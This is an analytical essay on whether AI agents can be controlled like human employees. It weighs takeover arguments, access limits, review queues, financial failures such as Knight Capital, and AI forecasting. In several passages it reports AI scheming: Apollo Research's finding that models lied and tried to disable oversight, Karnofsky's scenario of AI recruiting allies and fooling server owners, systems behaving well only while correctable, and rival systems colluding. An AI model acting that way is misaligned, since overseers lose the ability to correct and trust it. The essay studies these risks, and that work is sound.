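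Grace concedes much of the reply herself. AI systems can read much of what people have written down, and she guesses that they would be better than people at using it and at coordinating with one another. If so, a large group of them might have many of Bob's advantages without anyone's permission. Critics added that she was considering systems only slightly more capable than people, while developers would keep building stronger ones. They also doubted that control has to change hands openly, since people could legally own the whole economy and still find it increasingly hard to get what they want from it.

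She also argues that the case for catastrophe would apply to corporations, which pursue goals, do things far beyond any individual and have aims that differ from most people's. Corporations cause real problems but haven't ended civilisation, so she thinks the argument must explain why AI would be different. Her critics reply that a corporation consists of a limited number of people who coordinate poorly, while AI systems can grow in ways that a group of people can't. That seems a fair answer about the distant future, but it is less convincing about systems that still depend on companies for their computers and electricity.

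Grace also lists a limit unrelated to human speed, which is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No player can beat a competent opponent at tic-tac-toe, and forks are already about as good as they need to be. In contests, one side's gains may cancel the other's, as when an excellent AI prosecutor faces an excellent AI defence lawyer. Grace guesses that there is plenty of room for improvement in the areas that matter, but says this isn't obvious.

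Grace's point about trust is the closest to the comparison between agents and employees. People don't understand AI systems well enough to know what they value or how they will behave in a given case. An employer therefore has a reason to prefer a person with good software tools, even over an AI system that would have behaved perfectly. Grace presents this as a disadvantage for AI systems that a large enough lead in ability could outweigh.

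Distrust can delay the switch to an AI system without preventing it. Suppose a person with good tools does a job for $100. An AI system does it for $90, but the employer believes there is a 1% chance of a hidden mistake costing $2,000. That risk adds $20 to the system's average cost, bringing it to $110, so the employer chooses the person. If the system's price falls to $10, its average cost is $30 and the employer switches, even though it trusts the system no more than before.

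If the possible mistake would instead cost $1 million, the same 1% chance adds $10,000 to the expected cost of each job, and the employer should refuse the system even if it is free. Distrust is therefore a lasting barrier mainly where one action can do far more damage than the system saves. Access controls can lower that barrier. If a payment limit caps the loss at $5,000, the risk adds only $50, the total comes to $60, and the employer has good reason to give the system a job it would otherwise have kept for a person.

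## 2022 to 2024: speed, copying and competition

The employer in the last example weighed the risk of one AI system doing one job, and had time to decide. Since 2022, several writers have argued that employers won't be able to do this for long. They expect firms to run huge numbers of AI systems that work too fast for anyone to supervise, and to lose business if they stop to check.

### How many copies

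In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than humans could still overpower them by outnumbering them. Training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it, so the hardware that trained a model can run a great many copies. Karnofsky has since gone to work at Anthropic (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*).

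Karnofsky's figures build on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing a human-level system might need. He supposed that training takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. He put that at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If anything, this comparison understates the copies' work, because a copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee.

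The answer depends entirely on the ratio between the two costs, and neither is well known.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies working for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹³ | 32 million |

Later evidence suggests that running costs are falling quickly. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes research from Stanford University and the company Together AI on models that people can run on their own computers. On a set of chat and reasoning questions, accuracy per watt improved 5.3 times in two years, or about 2.3 times a year. If the efficiency of a human-level system improved at that rate, the same amount of electricity would run 28 times as many copies after four years. It is far from certain that the rate would carry over, because the researchers tested single questions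 and answers, whereas an agent may work for hours on one task.

More efficient training could instead reduce the number of copies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. If developers can train the first human-level system with a hundredth of the computing Karnofsky assumed, they may have only a hundredth of the hardware to run it on, as in the third row of the table. His figure could therefore be 100 times too high or too low. But even 3 million copies would be a very large workforce for one company.

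But copies of an AI need chips and electricity, which somebody has to supply. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard legal caps on the computing that developers may use to train and run AI. Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, thinks governments could enforce these caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

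Karnofsky thought that people's ability to switch off the servers would offer little protection. He expected AI systems to be able to recruit human allies who would rent servers for them, or to fool a company into thinking that its servers were busy with its own work. They would then earn money and pay for more copies. But in this part of his argument, he assumed for the sake of discussion that AI systems all over the world were working together to overthrow humanity. The argument also depends on some of them getting money or hardware that nobody meant them to have, which access controls are designed to prevent.

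### One decision to trust

Copies of an AI model raise a problem even if none of them tries to seize power. They share the same *weights*, the numbers that developers adjust in training and that determine how a model responds. A firm that runs 1,000 copies of one agent has therefore made a single decision about whether to trust it, even if each copy has its own login, whereas hiring 1,000 clerks would require 1,000 such decisions.

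Suppose each of the 1,000 clerks has an independent 1% chance of falling for a new kind of forged bill. If a forger sends one to every clerk, about 10 will pay, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 30 will. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's model has this weakness, in which case every copy has it. The average number of forged bills paid is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no copy pays and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. At $5,000 a bill, the firm would then lose $5 million instead of about $50,000.

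Correlated errors also weaken checking. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of bad payments, together they miss 1%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and overlooks the same payments, together they still miss 10%. Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, because they may have different instructions and files, and a model's output usually varies a little from one run to the next.

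Shared weights also have advantages. A firm can test one copy of a model on 10,000 old bills, far more trials than it could give a job applicant, and apply the result to every other copy as long as the new bills resemble the old ones. When the developer corrects a weakness, the firm can replace every copy at once.

The firm can also limit the damage without knowing anything about the weights. It can give each copy a separate login that opens only the files for its task, and a daily limit of $250,000 across all logins caps the day's total loss even if every copy fails in the same way at once.

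### A subordinate a thousand times faster

To illustrate the argument from speed, Aguirre asked the host of Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *AI* (2025) to imagine trying to control him if he ran a thousand times faster, physically and mentally. Even if he wanted to be a good employee, he would wait hours or days for each piece of feedback. If he were told to invent a fusion reactor, he would need to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, and he thought he would probably decide for himself.

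To such an employee, an hour's wait for the boss's reply lasts 1,000 hours, about half a working year. While the boss sleeps for eight hours, the employee has time for four years' work. Aguirre used smaller gaps in other versions. In *Keep the Future Human*, a chief executive's staff all work 100 times faster than the chief executive. In a later version that Clark describes, the company runs at 50 times its chief executive's speed, and its staff find well-meaning ways to bypass someone who is hardly ever available.

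However, Aguirre also made his imaginary self physically faster, and an AI agent isn't. An agent that designs a reactor in an afternoon still has to wait for the steel. A person finds waiting unbearable, but software can wait a week for approval at a checkpoint if its owner has built the checkpoint properly. The burden of the delay falls on the owner. Aguirre accepts some of this. He said that a system that has to keep asking its user for feedback runs at the user's speed, and that he was worried about autonomous systems, which don't ask. So his argument is partly a prediction about what owners will choose.

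His argument is also stronger against supervision than against limits set in advance. Nobody can follow the reasoning of an employee who does four years' work overnight, but the bank's software can instantly reject a $5,001 payment. Aguirre might answer with Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he cites. Roughly, it says that a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the thing it controls has ways of behaving. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligent system to a fern in charge of General Motors. That seems right if control means steering everything the system does. A payment limit doesn't have to match all the ways an agent can think, because it blocks only one kind of result, although somebody still has to know in advance which results to block.

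### The review queue

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each sends 20 permission requests an hour, for a total of 20,000. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request can handle 60 an hour, so the company needs about 333 reviewers working without breaks. With only 300, the backlog grows by 2,000 requests an hour and reaches 16,000 by the end of an eight-hour day.

Paying 333 reviewers may be sensible, depending on how much work each request covers. If a request takes a minute to review and covers work that would have taken a person an hour, each reviewer supervises the output of 60 people. By the earlier speed-up formula, that minute of human review limits the possible speed-up. If a request covers only a minute's work, the reviewer could do the work in the same time.

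The company might instead check a random 2% of requests. It would then need only seven reviewers, but nobody would see the other 19,600 requests an hour. This can work well for a fault that keeps recurring. Reviewers have a better than even chance of seeing it by its 35th occurrence, and a 95% chance by its 149th. Correlated errors help here, because finding the fault once reveals that every copy has it. But a single disastrous action has a 98% chance of going through unseen.

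The company can do much better by choosing which 2% of requests to read. Suppose only 2% could cause serious harm, and a fixed rule picks them out, such as "any payment to a new supplier". The same seven reviewers then see every dangerous request. But if the agents label their own requests as safe or risky, the company has to trust the agents again, and if people write the rule, it will miss any danger they didn't think of.

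### Knight Capital

Simple software with the authority to act had already done serious damage in minutes. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital built up billions of dollars of unwanted shares in 45 minutes, and eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, investigated and explained what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

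Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July it set out to install new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never retested the function.

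When the market opened, the router kept sending orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Checking those trades at a minute each would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to it, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Senior staff noticed the positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. The technology team then tried to fix the problem while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too, so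 all eight were now running it.

The account where the shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router, so it did not work as an access control. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about a second. The case supports Aguirre's doubts about people supervising fast systems, but it also supports relying on automatic limits.

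The Knight case is less encouraging about whether firms will install such limits. An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and had fixed little beyond that problem. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement of the rule (SEC, 2013).

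### Circuit breakers

The best-known automatic limits in finance followed the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when shares in some companies, notably Accenture, fell from about $40 to a penny within minutes, according to *SEC administers a flash crash antidote* (Barr, 2010). The stock market had used circuit breakers since 1988, but they responded only to a very large fall in the whole market and did not halt trading that day, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

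In June 2010 the SEC introduced trading pauses for individual stocks that fell 10% in five minutes. It later approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which also stops trading in a stock when its price swings too fast. It also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market from a 10% fall to 7%. Regulators can spend months debating a rule like this, and software then applies it faster than any trader could. This is a good reason to doubt that people are too slow to restrain fast machines.

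But a circuit breaker usually covers only the kind of failure its designers had in mind. According to the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, the agency had already expanded the pauses for individual stocks in September 2010, almost two years before Knight's accident. Those pauses respond to a share's price, but Knight's problem was the volume of its trading, and a firm can build up a ruinous position while most prices move only a little. Stopping trading can also do harm. Markets Media points out that the limit up-limit down rules occasionally obscure prices and prevent a share from recovering after a sharp fall.

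Trading on a stock exchange is also relatively easy to pause, because one regulator can impose the pause on everyone and most people can wait five minutes to trade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, contrasts this with war, in which automated systems might retaliate against one another before anyone could intervene. No regulator can halt both armies, and neither side wants to be the only one that stops.

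### When checking costs business

Firms can face a milder version of the same problem. In a paper published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that AI systems wouldn't have to scheme for influence that people gave them willingly. They warned that competition might force companies, governments and militaries to cut back on human checks. This could happen even if every manager involved would prefer to keep them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* extends the idea to most of society, arguing that people could gradually lose their influence because machines outcompete them in almost every role, without any AI system seeking power.

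Whether competition removes a check depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose an AI system does a job for $1 and a thorough human check adds $9. Without the check, one job in 1,000 goes wrong and causes $20,000 of damage, an average of $20 a job. A firm that has to pay for the damage spends $21 on each unchecked job and only $10 on each checked one, so competition favours the check. If nine-tenths of the damage falls on other people, an unchecked job costs the firm only $3, and a rival that checks its work can't match the firm's price.

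Rare disasters make this worse. If skipping a check gives a firm a 1% chance of ruin each year, about 90% of the firms that skip it will survive ten years. They will have had lower costs, and careful firms may have lost customers or closed. A manager looking at the survivors could easily conclude that the check was never needed.

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, already argues in his book *No One Works Here* for deliberately taking people out of decisions that machines can make better and faster. That may be good advice for many routine decisions, but Aguirre worries about where it leads. If a system's advice is good "over and over again", he asks, when does the person's role shrink to clicking a button to approve it?

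*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that companies will be more willing to develop safety measures if they can't sell their products without them and their competitors face the same standard. In the example above, a law requiring the $9 check would remove the careless firm's advantage. Holding the firm liable for all the damage would have much the same effect, if it could afford to pay.

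Bengio and colleagues recommend both approaches. They want developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, and governments to be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems and require access controls. Their warning therefore describes what may happen without such rules. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, disputed that warning in 2025. The rule that Knight broke also applied to its competitors, which shows that a government can impose a common standard on a very fast industry, although some firms may not meet it. Imposing a common standard on armies is harder because they answer to rival governments.

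### Staff who can refuse

Replacing people with AI also removes a check that organisations rarely planned. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) argues that companies, governments and armies behave better than their written rules require because they depend on human staff. Employees can quit, refuse an order or tell a journalist, and leaders who know this avoid giving some orders. The ACFE's fraud data offer some support for this argument, since tips exposed far more frauds than any other method.

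Needing many people's cooperation can be a strong protection against illegal orders, even if few of them are brave enough to refuse. If an order needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 comply is only about 8%. The true figure could be much higher, because employees influence one another and many organisations have persuaded large numbers of people to do terrible things. But a leader who can give the whole job to copies of one obedient model doesn't need any of those people to cooperate.

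An AI system can refuse too. Aguirre points out that ChatGPT won't help a user mix a poison. If a developer has trained a model to reject a certain kind of order, every copy may reject it, which would be a more dependable check than 50 nervous employees. But whoever trains the model would then control a choice that was once spread among thousands of employees, and a government or company with its own model could train it to refuse nothing.

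Least privilege and payment limits do little to prevent the danger Fisher describes, because they protect an organisation from its agents, and this danger comes from the people who set the limits. A finance manager who wants to steal can raise the agent's payment limit and approve every transfer. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to extend their oversight, with people still in charge. Governments would have to set up and fund this check, whereas organisations got the old one simply by employing people.

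## 2025: the case that AI agents can be managed like employees

Fisher worried about leaders whose agents obey every order. Three essays from 2025 took up the opposite worry, that agents will do things their owners don't want, and argued that organisations already know most of what they need to prevent it. Timothy B. Lee wrote two of them for Understanding AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the other, *AI as Normal Technology*, which is the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that classes AI with electricity and the internet. (They revisited it in 2026.) Put together, the essays support an argument along these lines:

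1. An AI system can have a large impact only if it has authority.
2. People decide how much authority to grant.
3. They won't trust an AI system further than they would trust a person.
4. The methods that limit people who have been given some trust also work on AI systems.
5. So AI will have only a bounded impact, however capable it becomes.

Nobody in this group made the argument in exactly this form, but each step has a source. Lee defends the link between impact and authority in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He points out that governments and large companies already control the resources a rogue AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people give a system authority over consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work.

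The claim that people will trust AI no further than they trust one another is partly inferred from Lee's writing, and surveys can test it. He comes close to stating it in his earlier essay for Understanding AI, where he writes that decision makers won't accept a plan they can't understand just because a superhuman AI wrote it. That essay's main point is the claim about existing methods. Lee thinks supervising an agent differs from supervising a person, but not by much.

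The conclusion is weaker than it may sound because, like a payment limit on each agent, it doesn't limit what all the agents do in total. People decide how many agents to run, so in a sense they still control the total, but AI can change a great deal without anyone trusting any single agent very much. The argument also assumes that agents stay within their authority and that people who only take an AI system's advice keep using their own judgement.

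### Scientists and politicians

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much as Grace did, that a very capable AI system would not automatically become powerful, because people owe their power more to knowledge and tools than to intelligence. Those tools now include AI, so the two compare AI with people who are using it, and they see no useful sense in which AI will be more intelligent than those people.

Lee's example in his review for Understanding AI is the Second World War. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and the mathematician Alan Turing helped Britain read encrypted German messages. None of them gained much political power. Lee thinks Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman were less intelligent than these three men, but they stayed in charge because only governments could enrich the uranium and intercept the messages.

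This is decent evidence that brilliant advisers don't automatically take over from the people they advise. But the sample is small, and most of the scientists in it wanted their side to win. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the bomb project, had no political power at the time, but his job gave him enough access to pass details of the weapon to the Soviet Union.

Lee also expects people to have AI systems on their side. He points out that anyone can avoid humiliation by a chess program by running a second copy and playing its moves, which should win about half the time. He thinks rival companies will match the first superhuman system within months. He therefore asks whether the best AI will be much smarter than people advised by the second-best AI.

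That reply fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument because it requires a lot of trust in the second AI. Someone who plays every move a chess program recommends has stopped using their own judgement. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and his co-authors object that there is no defence if both systems are working against their owners. They imagine an American and a Chinese system, each built to guard against the other, making a deal with each other.

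### Approving a task instead of a command

Lee had trouble with supervision himself when he tested Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes software by running commands on the user's computer. It asked for permission before doing anything potentially harmful, but he often didn't understand what it was trying to do or why. The requests soon annoyed him, so he gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He acknowledges in Understanding AI that this is precisely the dilemma Bengio and Hinton described. It is also a small example of the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor expect whenever a person has to approve every action.

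His solution was to restrict where the agent could work. Claude Code could reach only the files in the directory he had opened for it, so it couldn't read his email or damage his system files, and he could safely let it edit without asking permission. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went further by running each copy of the agent on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. When a copy finished, the user looked at the result and, if it was no good, deleted the copy and started another with different instructions.

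Reviewing the finished work instead of approving each command can save a lot of time. If a task takes 200 commands and each approval takes 30 seconds, the user spends 100 minutes on approvals, while reading the finished work might take 20 minutes. The finished work also makes sense on its own, whereas a single command may mean nothing without the rest. But nobody is watching while the agent works, so a weakness in the virtual machine becomes more dangerous.

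Narayanan and Kapoor offer other alternatives to having a person approve everything. An agent can learn to ask a person only when it is unsure or the stakes are high. A simpler and more reliable AI system can oversee a more capable one. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes they notice late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring machines. If they are right, many organisations will have more people available to review AI's work than they do now.

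They are less hopeful about relying on the model's judgement to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for an advertising campaign or a scam. Giving the model enough information about its user to find out would conflict with the principle of least privilege. They would rather improve the filters that catch fraudulent email, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

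### Proposal, review and execution

An agent's work on a virtual machine affects nobody until someone uses it. In Understanding AI, Lee describes several ways software companies already check changes and limit the harm from faults. They run automatic tests, have an experienced programmer read the new code, and record every change so that they can reverse it. They may also release a change to 1% of users first. For a service with a million users, a fault that got through the earlier checks would reach 10,000 people before the company withdrew the change. Companies developed these practices to deal with human mistakes, and not every company follows them. Lee thinks a video game startup might skip the review, while a large hospital system might test for months.

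Lee sees the same pattern in most important decisions. Somebody writes a proposal, and other people review it before anyone carries it out. Architects draw up plans for a factory before a company builds it, and scientists submit a clinical trial to a review board before they run it. He expects AI systems to write many of these proposals and help people evaluate them, but he thinks the people responsible will still insist on proposals they can read and criticise.

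He thinks review would add little delay, because carrying out a plan usually takes much longer than reviewing it. Even if an AI agent could design a perfect factory in five minutes, building it would still take months or years. A month of review adds about 4% to a two-year project. The argument is much weaker for software. If a change takes a minute to install, an hour of review accounts for nearly all the delay, so people are more tempted to skip it.

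A reader of Understanding AI raised a similar objection about physical danger, that nobody wants a bodyguard who has to wait for approval. Lee replied that combat is one of the harder cases. He expects armies to give machines some authority over tactics, with bad consequences, but thinks generals will keep decisions such as how many drones to send to one part of a battlefield. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, so only Lee's forecast supports this part of the argument.

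Lee also argues that human review will still be useful once AI designs are better than human ones. A chief executive who sees the plans for a factory may realise that she forgot to mention an important requirement, and local officials or contractors may know things that nobody has written down. That seems right, and it gives even a superhuman designer a reason to consult people. It doesn't show that people need a veto, because an agent could collect their comments and then make the decision itself.

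### Whether competition removes the reviewers

Bengio and his colleagues had warned that firms might have to cut back on checking or lose to rivals. Lee replies in Understanding AI that many organisations keep their bureaucracy even though they could already be far more productive with less. He argues that in finance, medicine or aviation, a serious mistake brings such heavy penalties and damage to reputation that extra speed isn't worth the risk. The people who approve decisions know this, and they don't get fired for holding too many meetings. He accepts that AI agents might push some organisations to take more risks at the margin.

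Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think poor safety contributed to these failures. Their four examples, which also include Tesla, are too few to establish that, but it is plausible because a crash is easy to trace to the car. They acknowledge that social media went differently. It is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. So the effect of competition on agents probably depends on how easily people can trace damage to whoever skipped a check.

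Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project think this approach pays too much attention to careful institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They saw it as an example of why AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are serious. Alexander and his co-authors reply that the boldest users set the pace. While hospitals deliberated over such tools, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions, according to a study they cite.

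If so, authority over patients' data and treatment may depend less on hospital policy than on thousands of private choices. However, doctors can use ChatGPT for a decision without letting it decide. Alexander, a doctor, describes typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI whether the plan has any problems, and the doctor still writes the prescription.

The reply has a better counterexample to the claim that systems must prove themselves first. In 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its Grok chatbot, which began publicly calling itself "MechaHitler". X took the chatbot down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

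### What keeps employees in line

Lee's argument allows for dishonest agents. In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that several leading models would sometimes lie to their users or try to disable oversight when researchers gave them conflicting goals. Lee calls the situations contrived but the finding important. He argues in Understanding AI that people scheme too, and that organisations have plenty of practice in limiting the damage.

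But controls on people depend heavily on the threat of punishment. Suppose a clerk could steal $100,000, an audit would catch the theft 30% of the time, and getting caught would cost the clerk $500,000 in future salary and reputation. The average gain is $70,000 and the average loss is $150,000, so even a purely selfish clerk stays honest, though the audit misses most thefts. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose. If it attempts the same theft for whatever reason, the audit will miss it 70% of the time. A firm that applies the same controls to agents may therefore find them weaker than it expected, because much of their effect on clerks came from fear of punishment.

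Reputation also helps an employer judge a clerk before the first day of work. The clerk's references draw on years of decisions at other firms, where a serious lapse might have ended the clerk's career. An agent's record may be far longer, but it may be a poor guide if the developer replaces the underlying model, which can happen overnight. Agents can also be harder to supervise because they work so fast. A supervisor can learn a clerk's habits over months and notice when something is off, but an agent can do a year's worth of unusual work in a morning.

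Even with all these advantages, controls on people sometimes fail badly. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets by its trader Jérôme Kerviel. He had previously worked in a department that processed and checked trades, and he entered fake trades to make his real positions look balanced. Those positions reached about €50 billion, more than the bank's market value. Kerviel had trading limits, supervisors and a career to lose. A French court convicted him in 2010.

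Lee could accept all of this, since he says that existing methods are neither free nor flawless, and Société Générale survived. But the case shows that a trader with modest authority can cause an enormous loss when a limit depends on records he can falsify. Kerviel also knew how the bank's checks worked, and a model trained on published text may know a good deal about common financial controls without having worked in a bank.

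In other ways an agent is much easier to limit than a person. A firm can restrict each copy to one task and record everything it does. It can also test the same agent in the same situation a thousand times with small changes. An employee wouldn't tolerate that, and the test wouldn't work because they would remember the earlier rounds. The firm can stop an agent mid-task without a disciplinary process. Narayanan and Kapoor add that investigators can examine the inside of a model for signs of deception, although how much they learn depends on their methods.

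Agents are easier than employees to confine and test, but harder to deter. This suggests that a firm should rely more on strict limits for an agent than it would for a clerk, and much less on occasional audits.

### Conduct before and after the promotion

Employers usually extend trust in stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI. In their example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this gradual extension of trust a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology.

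Testing of this kind works well for ordinary unreliability. If an agent prepares 1,000 payments without a mistake, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.3%, as long as future payments resemble the ones it has tested. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky argued that the most important test can't meet that condition, because an AI system might behave well while people can modify it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. He called this the "King Lear problem", after Shakespeare's king, who gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him and then learns what they are like once they have power over him.

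Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, whose engines switched on their emissions controls during laboratory tests and released up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could expose that by testing the cars on the road. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to give it a real opportunity to take control and see what it does, which nobody can do safely. He adds that if developers train a model to deceive less and then see less deception, the model may have become either more honest or better at hiding its deception.

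Small promotions are a partial answer. A firm that raises an agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $6,000 learns something about how the agent behaves with slightly more authority, and can easily reverse the decision. This works as long as no single promotion puts the agent in a position where the firm can no longer stop it. Lee advises never letting an agent reach such a position, which would avoid the problem. But an agent's opportunities also depend on things the firm doesn't control, such as how many other firms use the same model.

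Karnofsky also mentions a possibility more favourable to Lee, that training might produce systems that deceive people only when they expect to get away with it. This trait would be useful if organisations audited the systems often and unpredictably, and it would make agents more like employees.

### Whether the argument needs a limit on intelligence

Lee ends his first essay by saying that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. The Understanding AI reader who doubted that sandboxes and human approval could contain a very capable system thought Lee should have said this at the beginning, because his argument fails for anyone who expects such a system. Another reader expected that people would soon need other agents' help to review agents' work.

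In his September review for Understanding AI, Lee argued more precisely that superhuman intelligence would not necessarily bring overwhelming power. He expects enough progress over the next decade to take the possibility of superhuman AI seriously, and thinks people who dismiss it as too distant are complacent. But he says living things, wars and elections are so complicated that even the cleverest planner has to try things out and wait for the results. A system that understood DNA better than any biologist, for example, would still need to run experiments.

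That is a good reason to doubt that an AI system could plan a world takeover in a week, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could fool a manager or find a flaw in one company's software. Those are much smaller problems than predicting an election, and the system might be able to make many attempts.

The argument could also fail without superintelligence if people trust AI too readily. One of Lee's readers argued that people already defer to experts and will defer to AI too if their bosses and suppliers keep telling them it is superhuman. Lee replied that the legal profession had learned from some lawyers who got into serious trouble for filing AI-written documents without checking them. He expects this kind of trial and error to continue. Trial and error works only if somebody notices the mistakes and they are small enough to learn from. Another reader feared that a single oversight at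 a large enough firm could start a chain of failures.

Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project think control is invaluable while AI systems are close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. But they compare superintelligence to a hostile intelligence service. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal but not an agency with a government's resources, and the CIA has never been able to rely on computer security enough to stop worrying that its own staff might be Russian spies.

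This comparison is also with employees, but it counts against Lee's argument. Employers who entrust someone with a great deal usually care about that person's loyalty as well as the limits on their access. But intelligence agencies restrict what even loyal staff can see, so the comparison supports relying on both loyalty and access limits.

### A prediction about forecasting

Much of this disagreement is hard to settle because it concerns systems that don't exist yet, but Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that researchers can check. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expected human performance at both tasks to be close to the best possible because chance plays a large part in each.

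In their reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander and his co-authors agreed that forecasting ability must have some limit but saw no reason to put it at the human level. People had become much better at forecasting since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it formally. He later identified "superforecasters" who do far better than most people, so anyone who had taken an earlier record as the limit would have been wrong.

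In February 2026, professional human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems level with superforecasters on a continually updated set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

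The result is impressive, but it doesn't match the prediction closely. According to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, the Cup's questions included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Only the last is clearly political. The Cup also didn't set AI systems against a team of superforecasters working together, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor particularly had in mind.

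Luck also matters in a contest like this. AI systems with the same skill as the people would have had a 50% chance of taking at least three of the top five places if they made up half the entrants, but less than a 1% chance if they made up a tenth. So the strength of the result as evidence depends heavily on what share of the entrants were AI.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written shortly before the Cup ended, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company and so has some reason to be enthusiastic, thinks AI forecasters are now close to human performance. He attributes this mainly to speed, since a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also notes that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information, which makes it harder to compare humans with AI.

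A clear and growing AI lead on geopolitical questions would refute the prediction, but parity wouldn't. If people really are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stall. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Alexander's own blog, Astral Codex Ten, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. But it reports that experts still think AI forecasters are worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People making decisions often need answers to conditional questions.

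The new AI forecasters already influence some decisions they have no authority to make. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy their forecasts, and that Mantic, a British company, has worked for the UK government.

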